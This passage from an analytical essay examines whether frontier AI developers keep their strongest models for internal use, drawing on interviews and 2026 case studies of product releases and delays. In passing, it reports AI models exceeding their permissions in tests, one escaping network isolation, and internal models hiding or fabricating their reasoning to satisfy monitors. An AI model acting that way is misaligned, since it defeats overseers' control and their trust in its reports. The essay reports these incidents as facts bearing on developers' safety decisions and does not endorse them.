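| The company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
| Outsiders can put the model to more valuable uses | 4 |
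| Secrets would leak or others would make the same discovery | 3 |

Scarce computing power plays little part in the published arguments, but ten interviewees raised it. A chip serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If that ratio held for every chip, no developer should rent any out for less than ten times what it cost. The ratio is more likely to hold for the first chips, which go to the most promising experiments, than for the last. In 2026, Google gave its own frontier research priority on its chips but still rented many to customers.

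One researcher at a frontier company made another version of the shopping-centre objection, saying that developers have "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world because they know far less about every other field than about AI. A start-up founder thought that researchers underestimated the need to raise money, and gave a figure of $20 billion a year. Fourteen months later, Anthropic raised four times that amount in a single share sale.

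These results are better evidence of the reasons people find persuasive than of what developers will do. Field and colleagues did not choose people at random, and only 25 of the 182 they invited took part. Ten of the 25 came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, and seven were invited because they had published on related subjects. The sample probably overrepresents people who had thought a lot about AI automating its own development, and who might take the prospect of secret models more seriously than most.

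One author developed the categories of reasons, and no second person checked them. For the results on whether developers would keep their models, the team had Claude, Anthropic's model, classify each participant's position from the transcript. With only 20 clear answers, a few misclassifications could turn an even split into a majority either way.

The interviews also took place before most of the growth in developers' sales. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, which puts the earlier figure at roughly $2.6 billion. When the researchers made their predictions, a developer would therefore have given up much less income by withdrawing its models.

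### The premises and the precedents compared

| Premise | Medallion | Trading firms | Google's infrastructure | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth more when rivals lack it | Yes, because of crowding | Yes for signals, no for most software tools | Mainly against other search engines | Plausible for trading and AI research, weak for most office work |
| Owner can run the business itself | Yes | Yes | Yes, since it built the systems for its own services | Yes for AI research, unproven in most other industries |
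| Lead lasts long enough | Yes, more than 30 years of high returns | Varies with the signal | Yes, about ten years for Borg | Doubtful: perhaps 6 to 12 months over open-weight models |
| Own use earns more than lost sales | Yes | Usually, for a signal nobody else has | Yes at first, less clearly once it had a cloud business | Unlikely if all sales stop, possible if the second-best model stays on sale |
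| Owner can do without outside money | Yes, since about 2005 | Yes for Jane Street, which borrows but has no outside shareholders | Yes | No for Anthropic and OpenAI, more nearly for Google |
| Advantage stays secret in use | Mostly | Mostly, though trading reveals some information | Google published many designs but kept the code | Own use prevents distillation but not independent discovery |

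## What AI developers have done with their strongest models so far

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all put new flagship models on sale in November 2026, four months after Big Technology's column suggested that developers might do better to keep their best models for themselves. Sam Altman rejected that idea in July, but OpenAI depends on API customers and he had good reason to reassure them. What the three companies have done since is better evidence than his statement.

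So far, AI developers have mostly used new models themselves for a few months and then sold them. When they held a model back for longer, they usually gave safety as the reason. Withholding a model because it is dangerous does not show that keeping it is profitable. Drug design comes closest to the in-house use that advocates have in mind.

### The models on sale

Developers charge API customers by the token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists these prices for a million tokens:

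| On sale from | Model | Developer | Text the model reads | Text it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $2, then $4 from December | $10, then $20 from December |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 | $40 |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | $3 | $15 |

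Of these five, TecAdmin lists only Mythos 5.2 as restricted, with access limited to organisations that Anthropic has verified. Fable 5.2 costs 20 percent less per token than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had launched only in September. Later that month Anthropic released Opus 5.5. It reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model matches Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. Companies that wanted customers to settle for older models would have little reason to cut the price of new ones.

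But the newest model on sale may not be a developer's best. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. That would fit the compromise of selling the second-best model and keeping the best. Why the companies hold models back therefore matters more than how many they launch.

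### Four months with Claude Mythos

Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 and put them on general sale in June. In between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave these dates in October in reply to a critic. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he listed the delay among nine decisions that had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. He thought the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

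Anthropic began general sales of Mythos once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. That timing is more consistent with concern about misuse than with a wish to profit from keeping the model to itself.

The restricted period before general sales took up about half of Mythos's lead in one skill, exploiting software flaws. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at this skill. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos and four months after general sales began.

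Amodei had a reason to stress the sacrifice, which was probably only financial. Anthropic gave up four months of sales, but its own researchers could presumably use Mythos during that time, while most other companies could not. A delay like this reduces a developer's income but protects its lead in research.

Anthropic's sales grew after June. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and its nine-month total implies about $16.9 billion in the third quarter alone. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, judges that growth slowed in that quarter. These totals can't show how much Anthropic would have earned by selling Mythos in February.

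Anthropic now sells the same model in two versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) states that they differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, while Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on work in cybersecurity and biology, goes to organisations in the company's trusted access programmes.

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 cost the same per token. A seller that restricted Mythos to profit from its scarcity would probably charge more for it, so the equal prices fit a safety motive better. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5.2, the public version, also blocks about 55 percent fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, so its lawful users lose less than before.

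### Models held back in autumn 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI began selling a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due. This short delay makes it unlikely that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 to keep it for itself.

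OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past the barriers isolating it from outside networks. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the dates on 18 November. A developer that wants its models only for its own use has as much reason to avoid such an interruption as one that wants to sell them.

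Anthropic announced delays of its own on 30 November. It had put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the paused releases to safeguards too weak to prevent misuse. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so the pause presumably concerns newer models.

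The delay to internal deployment is the more revealing decision. If Anthropic had wanted to keep the model for its own profit, it would have stopped sales but let its staff keep using it. By limiting staff use too, it postponed the benefit that in-house use is supposed to bring.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays "costly". Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, but the rise may not show that a developer can withhold models without losing access to investors' money. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever Anthropic announced.

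Some employees want their companies to go much further. Mills's sources described debates at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Business Today's *'Stop training new models': OpenAI and Anthropic employees raise alarm* describes a middle course that would give outsiders business, science and mathematics applications built on a model, but not its full capabilities.

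This is close to what Big Technology recommended for commercial reasons. A developer that did it for safety would have to build the products and hire the sales staff that make it profitable to keep a model. It might then be less willing to release the model after solving the safety problem.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

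Both companies have nevertheless shown the public what unreleased models can do in mathematics. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by a model that it had not released. According to Mills, a mathematician at Anthropic has also presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. This fits the definition of in-house use, because outsiders can read the results but cannot use the models. But OpenAI gave the manuscripts away, gaining reputation and perhaps what its researchers learnt, so free proofs are a poor test of whether a developer earns more by using a model than by selling it.

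### Models that help build their successors

Developers have the most to gain from using their own models in AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate Claude's share.

The same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. A person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Anthropic's figure is a share of its work and OpenAI's claim is about a level of skill, so they don't show which company is ahead.

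Neither measure shows how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26 percent of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74 percent as long, so the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For it to go twice as fast, people would also have to do their share about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps with Claude's help.

Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers believed that AI accounted for much of the speedup. Anthropic's revenue also grew enormously over that year, so more staff and chips probably helped, and their effect is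 hard to separate from Claude's.

When models improve faster, the same delay before sale leaves customers further behind. Suppose a developer's customers get each model four months after its staff do. If the models gain one point a month on some test, customers are four points behind the staff. If the pace then rises to two points a month, customers are eight points behind, even though the delay is still four months.

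Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this kind of research the core of its business plan. He says the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its models learn to build better ones. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the prospectus also treats the practice as a risk, since a model could pass on hard-to-detect flaws. Anthropic plans to keep selling its models while doing this research, so its research use replaces sales only when researchers and customers need the same chips.

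Anthropic has now put a small limit on its own use of new models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have used Mythos in such research for about three and a half months before general sales began.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate how much such waits would delay the full automation of AI research. Requiring developers to wait 14 days before using each new model for research would delay it by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. Lifland stresses that these are middle estimates from a very wide range.

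### AlphaEvolve: own use, then a cloud service

Google used AlphaEvolve internally before offering it to customers, as it had with its TPUs. AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, and the system runs each new version and scores it automatically. The best versions become the starting points for the next round.

When Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it said AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning work to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide, which would be worth $700 million on machines worth $100 billion. By then, Google had been using the rule for more than a year.

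In December 2025 Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers. If a shipping company uses it to plan routes, Google still saves as much from its own scheduling rule. Google would have more to lose if another AI developer used AlphaEvolve to train a competitor to Gemini more cheaply. But customers get only the search tool, and Google can keep the programs it has already found with it. Similarly, a trading firm may publish its software tools but keep its trading signals secret.

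### Drug design

Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet founded in 2021, is a stronger case of lasting in-house use. It designs possible medicines with AI models that predict how proteins and other molecules fit together. Drug companies including Eli Lilly and Novartis have hired it to work on particular diseases. Isomorphic gives them the molecules it designs but keeps its most advanced models to itself.

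This arrangement might earn Isomorphic more than selling access would, partly because the drug company pays by results. Suppose the model raises a project's chance of producing a successful medicine from 10 to 12 percent, and a success is worth $2 billion. The model then adds $40 million to the project's expected value. A drug company may refuse to pay anything close to that for software it cannot judge in advance. If it instead pays Isomorphic when a molecule passes each stage of testing, it does not have to take the model's quality on trust. Isomorphic can then earn money from its secret without showing it to the buyer, which avoids the problem Arrow described.

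Clinical trials take years, so Isomorphic cannot yet show that keeping its models to itself earns more than licensing them would. Its example may not apply to general-purpose models either. A specialised drug-design model has few uses outside the pharmaceutical industry, so Alphabet gives up fewer sales by keeping it than it would by withdrawing Gemini, which customers use for tasks ranging from contracts to computer code.

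Anthropic moved further into this field in 2026 by buying Coefficient Bio, a start-up that applied AI to drug research. A drug business of its own could eventually give Anthropic a reason to withhold its best models from other drug companies, but it is still seeking scientific users. TecAdmin reports that organisations can get Mythos 5.2 by passing a life sciences verification. Anthropic's *Announcements* page describes an October expansion of its science programme to 20 foundations, institutions and research groups.

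### Trading, and a hedge fund's open models

Claims that frontier developers secretly trade for themselves remain rumours, though trading is one of the advocates' favourite examples. Anthropic's published figures show that its revenue rose by roughly $31 billion in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Growth in usage fees and subscriptions adds up to $30.7 billion, so little of the increase could have come from trading. This does not rule out trading gains, which could appear elsewhere in its accounts. Anthropic also advertises Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for work in finance, so it is selling traders the kind of ability that it would need to keep from them.

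The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer is a better-documented link between trading and AI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, launched the AI developer DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money. High-Flyer keeps its trading systems secret, while DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models for anyone to download.

One owner can reasonably keep its trading signals secret and release its language model, because sharing the signals could reduce its profit much more. Suppose High-Flyer's signals earn $500 million a year. If it published them, other funds would trade on them too, and most of that profit would disappear. A language model does not contain those signals. It might add $10 million a year to the fund's profit by helping its researchers write code and read company reports. If other funds used the same model, they might compete away that $10 million, but the signals would still earn $500 million.

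In return, DeepSeek becomes better known, attracts researchers and benefits from improvements that outsiders make. It also sells access to its models through an API, but it needed that income less than OpenAI or Anthropic did because a hedge fund funded it.

High-Flyer had the capital, data and experience to use a good model for trading, and it still let DeepSeek give the models away. That counts against the idea that a frontier model is worth most to a trader who has it alone. But High-Flyer may have expected competitors to get equally good models soon anyway. It could also train a private version on its own data without outsiders knowing.

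### How long the reservations last

Developers have kept technology back for anything from a few weeks to several years:

| What the developer kept | Apparent reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| First Mythos-class models | Safeguards against cyberattacks | About four months |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | It exceeded its permissions in tests | OpenAI sold a newer model within weeks |
| AlphaEvolve | Savings in Google's own data centres | More than 18 months |
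| Anthropic's newest models | Safeguards against misuse | Still unreleased at the end of November |
| Isomorphic's best drug-design models | Its own drug business | No general sale so far |

In the first and third rows, the developer had a head start before selling the model, and in the second, OpenAI replaced a product. These rows are weaker evidence than they seem that developers reserve models only temporarily, because a reservation has an end date only if the developer eventually sells the model. A model that a company intends to keep for good would appear among the unfinished cases, where it would look the same as one still in testing.

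Of the developers in the table, only Isomorphic has a clear commercial reason to keep its models for its own use over the long term. For general-purpose models, the evidence up to December 2026 supports a head start of some months for the developer, with safety delays that may or may not become longer.

Outsiders can see when a model goes on sale, but they usually have to rely on the developer to learn when its staff started using it. Delays to training are similarly hard to verify. Anthropic said in November that it had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the work begin. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company's October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there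 would carry legal risk.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one group of models and be using its chips for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Even if the delay is real, its effect is disputed. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's forecasting model, the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause.

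Evaluators inside the companies could answer some of these questions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants the law to give them roughly the same access as employees. With that access, evaluators could record when staff first use a model, what they use it for and when its safeguards are ready. If a developer kept using the model to make money after the safeguards were ready but still refused to sell it, the evaluators would have evidence of a commercial motive that customers could not get.
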